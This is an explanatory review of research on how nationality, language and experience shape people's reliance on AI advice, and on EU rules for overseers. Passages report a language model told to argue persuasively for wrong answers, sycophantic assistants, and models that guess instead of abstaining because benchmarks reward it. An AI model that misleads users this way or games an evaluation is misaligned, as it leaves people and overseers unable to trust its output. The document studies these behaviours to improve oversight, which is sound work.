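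But if Japanese participants felt the same as Germans and only gave answers one-fifth closer to the midpoint of 4, their averages would be 5.00 for trust, 5.39 for acceptance and 2.57 for fear. That would account for all of the gap in trust, slightly more than all of the gap in acceptance and nearly two-thirds of the gap in fear. It wouldn't explain why Japanese participants expected to enjoy the robot more than Germans did. Karpus and colleagues checked their own data for this tendency to answer near the midpoint and found that Japanese players were as willing as Americans to report strong emotions after both players had cooperated.

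Even without these complications, nationality would be an imprecise measure of which stories people know, because that varies within each country. Suppose that 90% of Japanese people and 30% of Americans grew up with stories about friendly robots, and that these stories raise trust by 0.2 standard deviations. The average difference between the countries would be only 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12 standard deviations. A study would need about 1,100 people in each country to detect a gap that small reliably, and the result still wouldn't show whether the gap came from stories like Astro Boy or from differences in job security.

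## Advice taking in India, the OECD countries, China and Germany

Countries may also differ in how readily people take advice from any source. If so, people in one country might rely on AI more than people in another because they are more willing to take advice, whatever films and cartoons they grew up with.

### Estimating rainfall

*The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025) compared 142 Chinese and 149 German university students. The students played meteorologists estimating the annual rainfall in twelve regions. For each region, they saw three or six measurements from different weather stations and made an estimate. They then saw the estimate of a colleague who had three or six other measurements, and could revise their own.

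The average weight of advice was 0.44 for the Chinese students and 0.37 for the Germans. The colleague had as much information as the students overall, so the ideal average was 0.50 and both groups gave the advice too little weight. The Germans most often ignored the advice, while the Chinese students most often moved halfway toward it.

An earlier comparison of French and Japanese students had also found a gap, with the Japanese students taking more advice, but its questions were probably harder for them. The questions included the completion date of the Empire State Building and the year of Marilyn Monroe's death, and the Japanese students' first estimates were much less accurate. People take more advice when a task is hard, as Bogert and colleagues found with crowd photographs, so nobody could tell how much of the gap was cultural.

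Schultze and Chen removed this problem by supplying all the information. The measurements were equally precise and had no systematic error, so the best first estimate was their average, which requires only secondary-school mathematics. The regions had numbers instead of names, and every student saw the same measurements and advice. The researchers also checked whether one group was better at averaging, and found that both groups' first estimates missed the average of the measurements by almost the same amount.

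The students knew from the instructions that the colleague was not a real person and that a computer simulated the colleague's estimates to match what a typical participant would do. Beliefs about computers could therefore have had some influence. But a program that imitates an ordinary student is very different from the image of a hyper-rational machine, so faith in flawless machines probably doesn't explain why the Chinese students were more open to advice.

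The Germans were better at adjusting to the quality of the advice. The ideal weight on the advice is the colleague's share of all measurements. It is 0.50 when both have the same number, 0.67 when the colleague has six and the student three, and 0.33 when those numbers are reversed. Starting from equal numbers, doubling the colleague's measurements should raise the weight by 0.17, and doubling the student's should lower it by the same amount.

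| Change in weight of advice | Ideal | Chinese students | German students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague has 6 measurements instead of 3 | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Student has 6 measurements instead of 3 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.04 |

The Chinese students were thus closer to the ideal on average, and the Germans responded more to the strength of the evidence. These advantages nearly cancel out. If every student had started from the average of the measurements and given the advice their group's typical weight in each situation, the advice would have cut mean squared error by about half in both groups.

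Schultze and Chen suggest that the Chinese students' averaging reflects a collectivist preference for compromise, and that the Germans cared more about autonomy. They also mention that Germans may be less comfortable with ambiguity and so dismiss a conflicting opinion, or that Chinese students may have felt more obliged to make an effort for the experimenter. The Chinese students were also about five years younger than the Germans.

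The gap of 0.07 is small compared with the differences between experiments in the same country. Average weights of advice range from below 0.20 to almost 0.80 in published German studies, and from 0.24 to 0.65 in Chinese ones. If one experiment on AI advice from each country gave different results, it would therefore be a mistake to attribute the difference to culture.

### Drone missions with two advisers

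A better approach is to measure, in each country, how much people rely on AI and how much they rely on similar advice from a person:

AI-specific difference = (reliance on AI − reliance on people, in country 1) − (reliance on AI − reliance on people, in country 2)

Suppose that Chinese participants gave a weight of 0.50 to an AI's advice and 0.44 to a person's, and that Germans gave 0.43 and 0.37. The Chinese participants would rely on AI more than the Germans, but the AI label would add 0.06 to the weight in both countries. The AI-specific difference between the countries would be zero, so there would be no reason to attribute the gap in reliance on AI to stories about machines.

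For *From OECD to India*, Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) recruited 302 people in India and 351 in countries belonging to the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy nations. About three-quarters of the OECD participants were in Europe. Participants played a drone operator trying either to save as many people as possible in rescue missions or to minimise deaths in defence against terrorists. Some made the decision themselves after receiving advice. Others reviewed an expert's decision and could change it, which is closer to an overseer's job.

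Each participant faced four decisions with an AI expert and four with a human one. They had 30 seconds to choose among three options, which differed in the number of people they might save and their chance of success. A typical decision was whether to take a risk that would save more people on average or choose the option most likely to save at least someone.

Afterwards, participants rated how capable and how moral each expert was. They had also rated, from 1 to 7, how responsible each expert was for the outcome. The averages below follow from the paper's regression coefficients.

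| Average rating | India | OECD countries |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI | 5.22 | 5.66 |
| Capability: human expert | 5.46 | 5.14 |
| Morality: AI | 4.99 | 4.35 |
| Morality: human expert | 5.64 | 4.98 |
| Responsibility: AI | 4.49 | 2.60 |
| Responsibility: human expert | 5.10 | 4.30 |

OECD participants thought the AI was more capable than the human expert, and Indian participants thought the opposite. Both groups trusted the human more on moral grounds. The groups differed most on responsibility. Indian participants held the AI much more responsible than OECD participants did, and also assigned more responsibility to its programmers and sellers.

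Participants in India and the OECD countries felt about equally responsible (5.85 and 5.95), so the Indian participants were not passing their own responsibility on to the AI. This matters because someone who can blame the machine might check it less carefully.

None of these differences appeared in what people did. Although the two groups disagreed about which expert was more capable, both followed the AI's advice about as often as the human's. The estimates rule out a gap of more than about five percentage points in either sample, and they imply that both groups followed advice about 54% of the time overall.

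Participants may simply have ignored both experts for the most part, which would also explain this result. The experts recommended the option most likely to succeed half of the time and the option with the best average outcome the other half. A participant who always preferred one of these and paid no attention to the advice would have agreed with it in 50% of cases, only slightly less than the observed 54%. Participants gave no answer before seeing the advice, so this explanation can't be checked.

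The experiment can't measure calibration or sensitivity, because Agrawal and colleagues deliberately gave the dilemmas no correct answer. The samples differed in more than nationality. The Indian participants came from a different recruitment website, were about ten years older on average, and were much more likely to be men and to have studied mathematics. The differences in trust largely remained after adjusting for age, gender, education and several attitudes.

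### AI authority in India

The Indian participants' doubts about the AI are surprising, because other research describes Indian attitudes to AI as unusually favourable. In research reported in 2022, researchers interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459, and 79.2% of the survey respondents indicated that they accepted decisions made by AI. The researchers called this "AI authority", meaning that people regard AI as having a legitimate power to influence their actions, without needing much evidence of its capabilities.

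Part of the contrast may come from whom people compare the AI with. In the drone missions, participants compared it with a human expert. A loan applicant may compare an AI with a slow, prejudiced or corrupt bank clerk. In Berlin, Rieger and colleagues found that participants trusted an AI less than a human expert but more than a novice.

AI authority could come from stories, experience or both. News reports, advertising and political speeches about technology as the route to national progress are stories in the broad sense. They can make people expect a lot of AI without informing them about any particular system. Bad experiences with officials, doctors or banks, by contrast, give people real information about the human alternative to AI. Agrawal and colleagues cite a similar argument that minority groups may be less averse to algorithms because human health systems have discriminated against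 them.

This second source can make it reasonable to accept an AI's decision even for someone who knows little about the AI. If a clerk judges 60% of loan applications correctly, an AI that is right 70% of the time is an improvement. But someone who knows only that the clerk is unreliable can't tell whether the AI is right 70% of the time or 50%. Unlike an applicant, an overseer can also use their own judgment instead of the AI's. A bank employee who approves everything the system recommends because they remember corrupt colleagues may be deferring to a system that is less accurate than they are.

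The researchers described four attitudes that left Indian users vulnerable: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. Self-blame could be especially harmful in an overseer, because it would keep them from learning from a system's errors. For example, suppose Carla, the invented overseer who started with a belief equivalent to having seen 19 right outputs and 1 wrong one, sees 100 outputs, of which 80 are right.

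| How Carla treats the 20 errors | Her estimate of the system's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counts all of them against the system | 99/120 = 82.5% |
| Blames herself for half and leaves those out | 99/110 = 90% |
| Blames herself for all of them | 99/100 = 99% |

An overseer who assumes she entered the data wrongly whenever something goes wrong ends up thinking the system is nearly perfect. If one error were enough to destroy her trust, she would reach the opposite conclusion from the same outputs. However, the evidence for these attitudes comes from what people said about AI, and it is still unknown how often self-blame leads Indian overseers to accept wrong outputs.

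### "I think it's" in four languages

Even the same person may treat an AI's answers differently in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied phrases that express certainty or doubt, such as "I'm 100% sure it is" and "I think it's". They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese.

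Participants saw difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with 30 in English and 30 in their other language. For each question they saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. Averaged across the four languages, they relied on confidently worded replies 65% of the time.

To find out how dangerous this was, Rathi and colleagues also measured how often confident answers were wrong. They had three language models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language, on subjects from a standard test of knowledge, and told the models to express certainty or doubt. They then combined the two results:

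over-reliance risk = share of confident answers that are wrong × share of confident answers that people rely on

The risk is the estimated chance that a confidently worded answer is wrong and the person relies on it anyway. For GPT-4o in English, for example, it is 0.113 × 0.663, or about 7.5%.

| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
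| Confident answers people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Over-reliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The risk of people relying on a confident but wrong answer was highest in Japanese, at about 1.6 times the risk in English. Confident answers were wrong about 1.3 times as often in Japanese, and people relied on them about 1.2 times as often. People also relied more on answers that expressed doubt in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues point out that Japanese speakers routinely soften what they say, so a phrase like "I think" is weaker evidence of doubt. GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, but readers partly ignored the hedges. French and German readers treated expressions of doubt much as English readers did.

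A company that tested its warnings only on English speakers could therefore overestimate how well they work elsewhere. For example, an overseer in Osaka might read "I think the scan is normal" as a polite way of saying that it is.

The risk measure multiplies the two rates, which requires the strong assumption that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. That is reasonable when they see only the first few words, but an overseer who reads the whole answer may catch some of the errors. The two rates also come from different sets of questions.

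The measure also leaves out how often an AI sounds confident. GPT-4o used confident wording in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and at most 41% of its Japanese ones. The share of all answers that were confident, wrong and relied on would then be about 3.1% in English, 5.1% in German and no more than 4.8% in Japanese, so Japanese would no longer have the highest figure. A complete comparison would also count wrong answers that people relied on despite a hedge. These would add more to the Japanese total than if readers took the hedges at face value.

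People can be well calibrated and still run a high risk of relying on a wrong answer. GPT-4o's confident Japanese answers were right 85% of the time, and people relied on 79% of them. In English the figures were 89% and 66%. If the accuracy rates carried over to the geography questions, people were better calibrated in Japanese than in English, despite the greater risk. But they would have relied just as much on the same wording from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model whose confident Japanese answers were wrong 70% of the time, which put the risk at 55%. These models date from 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but people's reading habits probably change more slowly.

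Each participant worked in both English and Japanese, so differences between their responses in the two languages can't be due to different childhoods or films. The words themselves changed how much people relied on the AI. Researchers comparing Japanese and American overseers who each worked in their own language could easily mistake this effect for a cultural belief about machines.

### What international surveys measure

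The newest large surveys cover far more countries than any of these experiments. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries. Trust and use varied widely, and worry was high in Western countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults expressed positive feelings than negative ones in 34 of the 37.

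A Pew survey published five days before Gallup's seems much more pessimistic. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) also covers 37 countries and reports a mix of excitement and concern, with pessimism about jobs and inequality. The survey sampled more than 50,000 people, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). The two polls need not conflict, since someone can feel positive about AI and still expect it to destroy jobs. But neither feeling is an opinion about how often a system makes mistakes.

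Even questions about trust can refer to different things. In the Pew survey, people in several countries, including Malaysia and Pakistan, trusted China more than the United States or the European Union to regulate AI. This is trust in governments, and a respondent could have full confidence in China's regulators without trusting a chatbot at all.

An earlier survey, described in the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, measured trust in AI itself more directly. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, and more than half were unwilling to trust AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, report that people in emerging economies, notably India and China, were more trusting than people in advanced ones.

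Schultze and Chen's result suggests a reason for caution about China, since Chinese students also took more advice from a simulated colleague who was no better informed than they were. For India, the survey results differ in direction from those of the drone experiment, where Indian participants rated the AI as less capable than OECD participants did. Everyone in the drone missions judged the same kind of adviser, but a general question about AI leaves people to imagine their own example, which might be a helpful phone app in one country and a program that rejects job applications in another.

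National averages can also hide who answered and how much they knew about AI. In its 2026 survey of 32 countries, Ipsos warns that its Indian respondents were more urban and of a higher social class than the population. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India. According to Stanford HAI's *public opinion* (2026), nervousness about AI rose more sharply in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed, a change too quick to be explained by the stories people grew up with.

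These surveys would not be evidence about calibration even with a larger sample, because calibration depends on the systems as well as the people. Suppose overseers in one country accept 90% of their system's outputs, and overseers in another accept 60% of theirs. If the first system is right 90% of the time and the second 60%, both groups are calibrated overall. If the systems were swapped, the first group would accept far too much and the second far too little, although their answers to a question about trusting AI might not change.

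## Whether a known track record displaces the story

The evidence overseers collect from using one system for months should eventually matter more than anything they saw in a film. For example, a new overseer who is an optimist might expect the system to be right 95% of the time, and a new overseer who is a sceptic might expect 60%, when the true figure is 80%. Each one's first belief carries as much weight as 20 cases of experience, and like Carla, they add every output to a tally.

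| Outputs seen | Optimist expects | Sceptic expects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| 20 | 87.5% | 70% | 17.5 points |
| 200 | 81.4% | 78.2% | 3.2 points |

After overseers have seen 200 outputs, their initial beliefs about the system hardly matter, but only if they find out whether each output was right or someone tells them how accurate the system is.

### Telling people the AI's score

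Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested disclosure with 545 Americans. Participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. They guessed who was genuine in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guess for each and chose between it and their own. They could win three dollars for a correct final answer.

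The guesses came from GPT-4, which was right on 56% of the full set of 132 transcripts. The researchers selected transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five each participant saw. They told half the participants the AI's score and the others nothing about its quality.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to AI's guess: not told | Switched to AI's guess: told | Change in accuracy: not told | Change in accuracy: told |
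|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

People who didn't know how accurate their AI was switched answers about equally often whichever AI they had. The worst AI lowered their accuracy from about 31% to 26%. People who knew that this AI was right only one time in five switched about a third less often, and their accuracy didn't fall.

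Participants who were not told the score expected the AI to get about three out of five right, close to the 56% that GPT-4 achieved overall. Those who expected more of it switched more often. Bhattacharya and colleagues blame the losses on the gap between this expectation and the AI's real performance, but the expectation was fairly accurate for the system overall. It misled participants because the researchers had selected transcripts on which the system failed. An overseer could make the same mistake with a program that reads most scans well but blurred ones badly.

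The evidence that disclosure restored performance is weaker than it first appears. With the worst AI, both groups finished at about the same accuracy, 26% for those not told and 25% for those told. Accuracy in the second group did not drop, because that group had started lower, at about 25%, before anyone saw the AI's guesses. The difference in starting accuracy was probably chance, but a group that starts with more right answers can lose more of them by switching. The fall in switching is better evidence that disclosure changed what people did.

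Telling people the AI's accuracy also didn't reduce under-reliance, as they switched to its guesses no more often. People with the best AI could have been right 60% of the time by always taking its guess, but they finished at 46% to 48%. To use a machine's track record well, people also need to know their own accuracy, and these people overestimated theirs. They had expected the AI to be right about 60% of the time, and their average confidence in their own guesses was also about 60%, but only about 37% of those guesses were right.

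### The usual course of trust

Most overseers have to learn at least partly from experience. In the first of two driving-simulator experiments published in 2019, 31 people rated their trust in an automated car from 1 to 7 after each time it overtook another vehicle. The car worked perfectly for about half of them, and their average trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72 during the drive. For the others, the car signalled a fault halfway through, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but was back at 5.74 after the next normal manoeuvre. By the end of the drive, trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

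Such a quick recovery may mean that the drivers learned little from the failure. If Carla had seen three good manoeuvres, one failure and another good manoeuvre, her expectation would have fallen from 95.7% to 91.7% and recovered only to 92%. But the drivers had some reason to be more forgiving, since the car had handled its own fault safely.

In the second experiment, some drivers learned in advance that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the system's sensors. They also experienced an emergency stop during practice. When the malfunction occurred, their trust dropped by only 0.08 points, compared with 0.47 among drivers who had not heard about the problem. The warning did not significantly lower trust at the start of the drive.

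Advance warning may therefore prevent the collapse of trust that a first error can cause in people who expect perfection. However, these two groups had only 12 and 11 members, and a significant drop in one but not the other does not establish that the groups differed. The experiments also measured only attitudes, so it is unknown whether informed drivers watched the road more carefully. In principle they could have, because they knew which situations were risky, which neither a film about clever machines nor a single figure for overall accuracy provides.

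In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people used an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their final answer was right. On a scale from 0 to 100, a correct recommendation raised their trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, while a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5 points. It therefore took about three correct recommendations to make up for a wrong one, which implies that people would gradually lose trust in an aid that is right less than about three-quarters of the time.

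Trust fell least, by 3.7 points, when people ignored the aid's wrong recommendation and got the answer right. It fell by 5 points when they had been right at first and the aid's recommendation led them to change their answer. The aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases, so a skilled overseer who catches most errors before they do damage might judge a system too favorably.

After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. But people's earlier attitudes still mattered. If two people used equally reliable aids but had started 10 points apart in their general tendency to trust machines, their trust still differed by about 4.5 points at the end. In the tally, this is roughly what would happen if the initial attitude counted the same as 33 cases of experience. At that weight, about 14% of the original difference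 would remain after 200 cases. The real figure could be lower, because some people choose high numbers on every scale, which would make their first and last ratings look more closely connected than their beliefs are.

### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, some participants had to learn how reliable the AI was without being told the correct answers. In the first three of its four experiments, students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with the language model GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student, this was the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, the model always disagreed with the student.

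In the first experiment, students saw the right answer after each conversation and adjusted quickly. When they disagreed with the model that was always wrong, 56% gave in during the first conversation and 35% during the fourth. With the model that was always right, the share rose from 80% to 95%. The progress was fragile, though. In the fifth conversation, when students were unsure of their answers, 61% still gave in to the model that was always wrong.

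The second experiment left out the feedback, and students showed no sign of learning. In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 90% of students if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong. The third experiment assigned feedback at random to 420 students, some of whom received only a one-line answer from the AI. Its fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The table shows how many of those who talked to the model gave up their correct answer.

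| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row was not statistically significant, so without feedback the model's record again made no detectable difference.

One reason is that the students knew too little to judge the model for themselves. Across the experiments, even answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time. If there are two possible answers, and the overseer and the system make their mistakes independently, then:

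agreement rate = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

where a is the overseer's accuracy and s is the system's. If a is 50%, the two agree half the time whether the system is perfect or always wrong, so agreement says nothing about the system. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time would agree with a system that is right 95% of the time in 86% of cases, and with one that is right 70% of the time in 66%. The radiologist could notice that difference without anyone revealing the answers. The students couldn't, and the researchers had also arranged for the model to agree with them in exactly two of the first four conversations. The result is therefore more relevant to people who ask an AI about things they don't know than to expert overseers.

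But the students did notice some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, students who got no feedback and disagreed with the model gave in 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. The false arguments still didn't make them trust it less in the fifth conversation. The researchers suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

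Students' trust also adjusted more than their reliance did. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong model as making more errors than the always-right one, but followed both equally often. In the first, where they had seen the correct answers, they rated the model's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 shortly after most of them had followed it again.

The researchers conclude that people start with high trust in language models and then lose it. In their fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, while human advisers persuaded 50%. The model's advantage seems to reflect a belief about AI that people already held, especially since 94% of those who talked to the model recognised it as an AI.

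The quality of the arguments is probably a better explanation. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics far more often. In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line answer from "the LLM Assistant". Among those who received feedback and disagreed with the first answer they saw, only about 30% followed it. If students had assumed that a machine would be right, the bare answer should have worked almost as well as a conversation.

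None of the experiments paid people for accuracy, and each participant had only five short conversations in one sitting. Months of use would give people more chances to learn, if they found out about the errors.

### Errors that overseers don't see

Rare errors are hard to learn from even when they are obvious. If a system is wrong once in 100 outputs, an overseer who sees 50 outputs has a 61% chance of seeing no error at all. The overseer would need to see about 300 faultless outputs in a row to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1%. Until then, someone who began by believing the machine is perfect has seen little to contradict that belief.

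Other errors come to light late or never. A court officer may have to wait two years to find out whether a person with a low risk score commits another crime. If the court detains someone because of a high score, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Even a visible bad outcome may have several causes. A company that follows an AI's advice and loses money can blame the advice, the market or its own managers.

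Overseers can also overestimate a system's accuracy by counting unchecked outputs as correct. Suppose that a system gets 20 of every 100 outputs wrong. An overseer checks 50 of the first 100, finds 10 errors and assumes the rest are right, which suggests an accuracy of 90%. Reassured, the overseer checks only 20 of the next 100, finds 4 errors and now thinks the system is 96% accurate, although 80% of the checked outputs were right both times. A flattering story about the system could start this process by leading the overseer to check too few outputs in the first round, and the overseer's own experience would then seem to confirm the story.

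In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. When users replied to an answer they could have checked, they asked for support or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Otherwise they carried on without visibly questioning it, although some may have looked the matter up elsewhere. The answers often gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a written web address.

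### Different systems, different records

Even an overseer who knows how one system behaves may be wrong about the next. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in six fields, measures, among other things, what models do when they can't answer correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including refusals. In late 2025, this rate was 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing to tests that reward right answers without penalising wrong ones, which gives developers a reason to build models that attempt every question.

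Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, but one gives wrong answers to 5% of the remaining 400 and the other to 88%. The first model gives 20 wrong answers and declines to answer 380 times, so about 3% of the answers it gives are wrong. The second gives 352 wrong answers, which is 37% of the answers it gives. Someone who believes that a computer answers only when it knows would rarely be misled by the first model but often by the second. Someone who has read that chatbots constantly make things up would be suitably careful with the second but would waste a lot of time checking the first.

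However, the rate doesn't measure overall accuracy. If the model that guesses more often answered 990 of the questions correctly, it would give only about 9 wrong answers, fewer than the model that guesses less. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro itself had the highest overall score of 40 models on the benchmark, mainly because it answered so many questions correctly. An overseer would need to know both how often a model can answer correctly and what it does when it can't.

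Track records also go out of date when a developer releases a new model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it put the model's hallucination rate, by its own count, at 2%, compared with 9.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On those figures, an overseer who had learned the old model's rate would have expected nearly five times as many hallucinations as the new model produced.

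A developer's own figures can change even faster. Archived copies of the announcement from earlier the same day gave 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance, and it kept changing the hallucination rate afterwards. An overseer who saw only the first figure for GPT-6 Astra would have expected about twice as many errors as one who saw only the second.

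## Designing the overseer's job

An organisation decides what its overseers read about a system, when they see its output and how they train, even though it can't choose which films they have seen and may have no reliable track record to show them. The European Union's AI Act regulates some of these decisions. Article 14 names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

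### What Article 14 requires

The Act separates providers, who develop an AI system, from deployers, who use it in their work. A hospital that buys a program for reading scans is a deployer. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely on the output automatically or too much.

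Deployers, by contrast, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, which doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty to make overseers aware of this bias, because the provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, the training and whether anyone is accountable for the result. All of these can affect how carefully people check.

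Article 4 sets a separate duty on AI literacy, which applies to AI systems of every kind. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support" the development of that literacy, and added that they do not have to guarantee a particular level in any individual. The stated reasons were that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms. According to *AI literacy*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the duty also covers contractors who use AI on an organisation's behalf.

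The literacy duty already applies, but the same regulation postponed the oversight duties from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as education, credit scoring and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which would normally include a program that reads scans. For now, a hospital has to support its radiologists' general knowledge of AI, but Article 14 doesn't yet oblige the program's supplier to help them stay aware of automation bias.

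### Whether awareness is enough

Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat the awareness duty as a duty to display a notice. An overseer can know about automation bias and still not know which outputs are wrong.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested something close to such a notice. Its 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then again after seeing advice from a language model. The advice carried a disclaimer about relying on it, highlighted uncertain passages, or left the answer implicit. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to accept good advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

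The disclaimer was about the AI's advice, whereas Article 14 is about the overseer's own habits, so this is not an exact test. Still, there is little reason to expect a notice about habits to do better, because it contains no more information about the case at hand. Warnings also don't reliably reduce reliance. In an earlier experiment, specific warnings about a sycophantic AI lowered people's trust in it but had a limited effect on its influence.

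Literacy training can do more than a notice if it includes practice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students worked with a language model on a science task, at least in the short term. It recommends that such courses teach practical habits as well as facts about AI, and that researchers measure students' behaviour in addition to asking them about it.

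Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, trained 60 people to write better prompts. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. After the training, the assistant copied their mistaken rankings less often, but errors from the conversation still appeared in its advice. The training improved the advice people received, which is useful, but this is different from teaching them to recognise bad advice.

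### Accepting less without choosing better

Over-reliance can fall because overseers judge better or because they reject more of everything. In the earlier invented example of a system that is right in 80 of 100 cases, overseer A accepts 80% of the outputs regardless of quality. Suppose A sees a frightening documentary about AI and now accepts only half, still at random. Or suppose A instead learns to check half of the outputs as well as the careful overseer B does, and treats the rest as before. A is still right 60% of the time after setting an output aside.

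| | A at first | After the documentary | After learning to check half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 64 | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 76 | 70 | 82 |

Both changes cut the number of accepted errors from 16 to 10, so they would look equally good in a study that measured only over-reliance. But the documentary makes A's decisions worse, because A now rejects 40 correct answers.

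*Adjust for Trust* reports an effect in doctors that looks much like the documentary's. The doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, saw an AI's diagnosis, decided again, learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI. They accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

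If trusting doctors accepted 60% of right diagnoses and 26% of wrong ones, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.90. If distrustful doctors accepted 32% and 8%, theirs was about 0.94. These estimates are rough because the 60% and the 8% also include times when trust was moderate, and doctors' trust depended partly on how well the AI had just done. But they suggest that trust changed how much advice doctors accepted and hardly changed how well they told right diagnoses from wrong ones. A story that "AI is dangerous" would probably have the same effect as low trust, since it applies equally to every diagnosis.

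The law may push providers towards this kind of caution. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 gives providers who want to comply an incentive to make overseers reject too many outputs, for instance by displaying doubts about them. The harm from rejecting correct outputs would fall on the deployer and the people whose cases are decided. More caution is still sensible where a missed error is far worse than a false alarm, but an organisation should choose it deliberately.

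### Deciding before seeing the output

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick, intuitive response so that people have to think. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions with 199 people: having them decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

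Recording one's own decision first can improve sensitivity because it reveals disagreements. Suppose an overseer is right 75% of the time alone, the system is right 90% of the time, there are two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. On average, they will disagree in 30 of 100 cases, and those 30 will contain 7.5 of the system's 10 errors. The overseer can then recheck 30 cases instead of 100.

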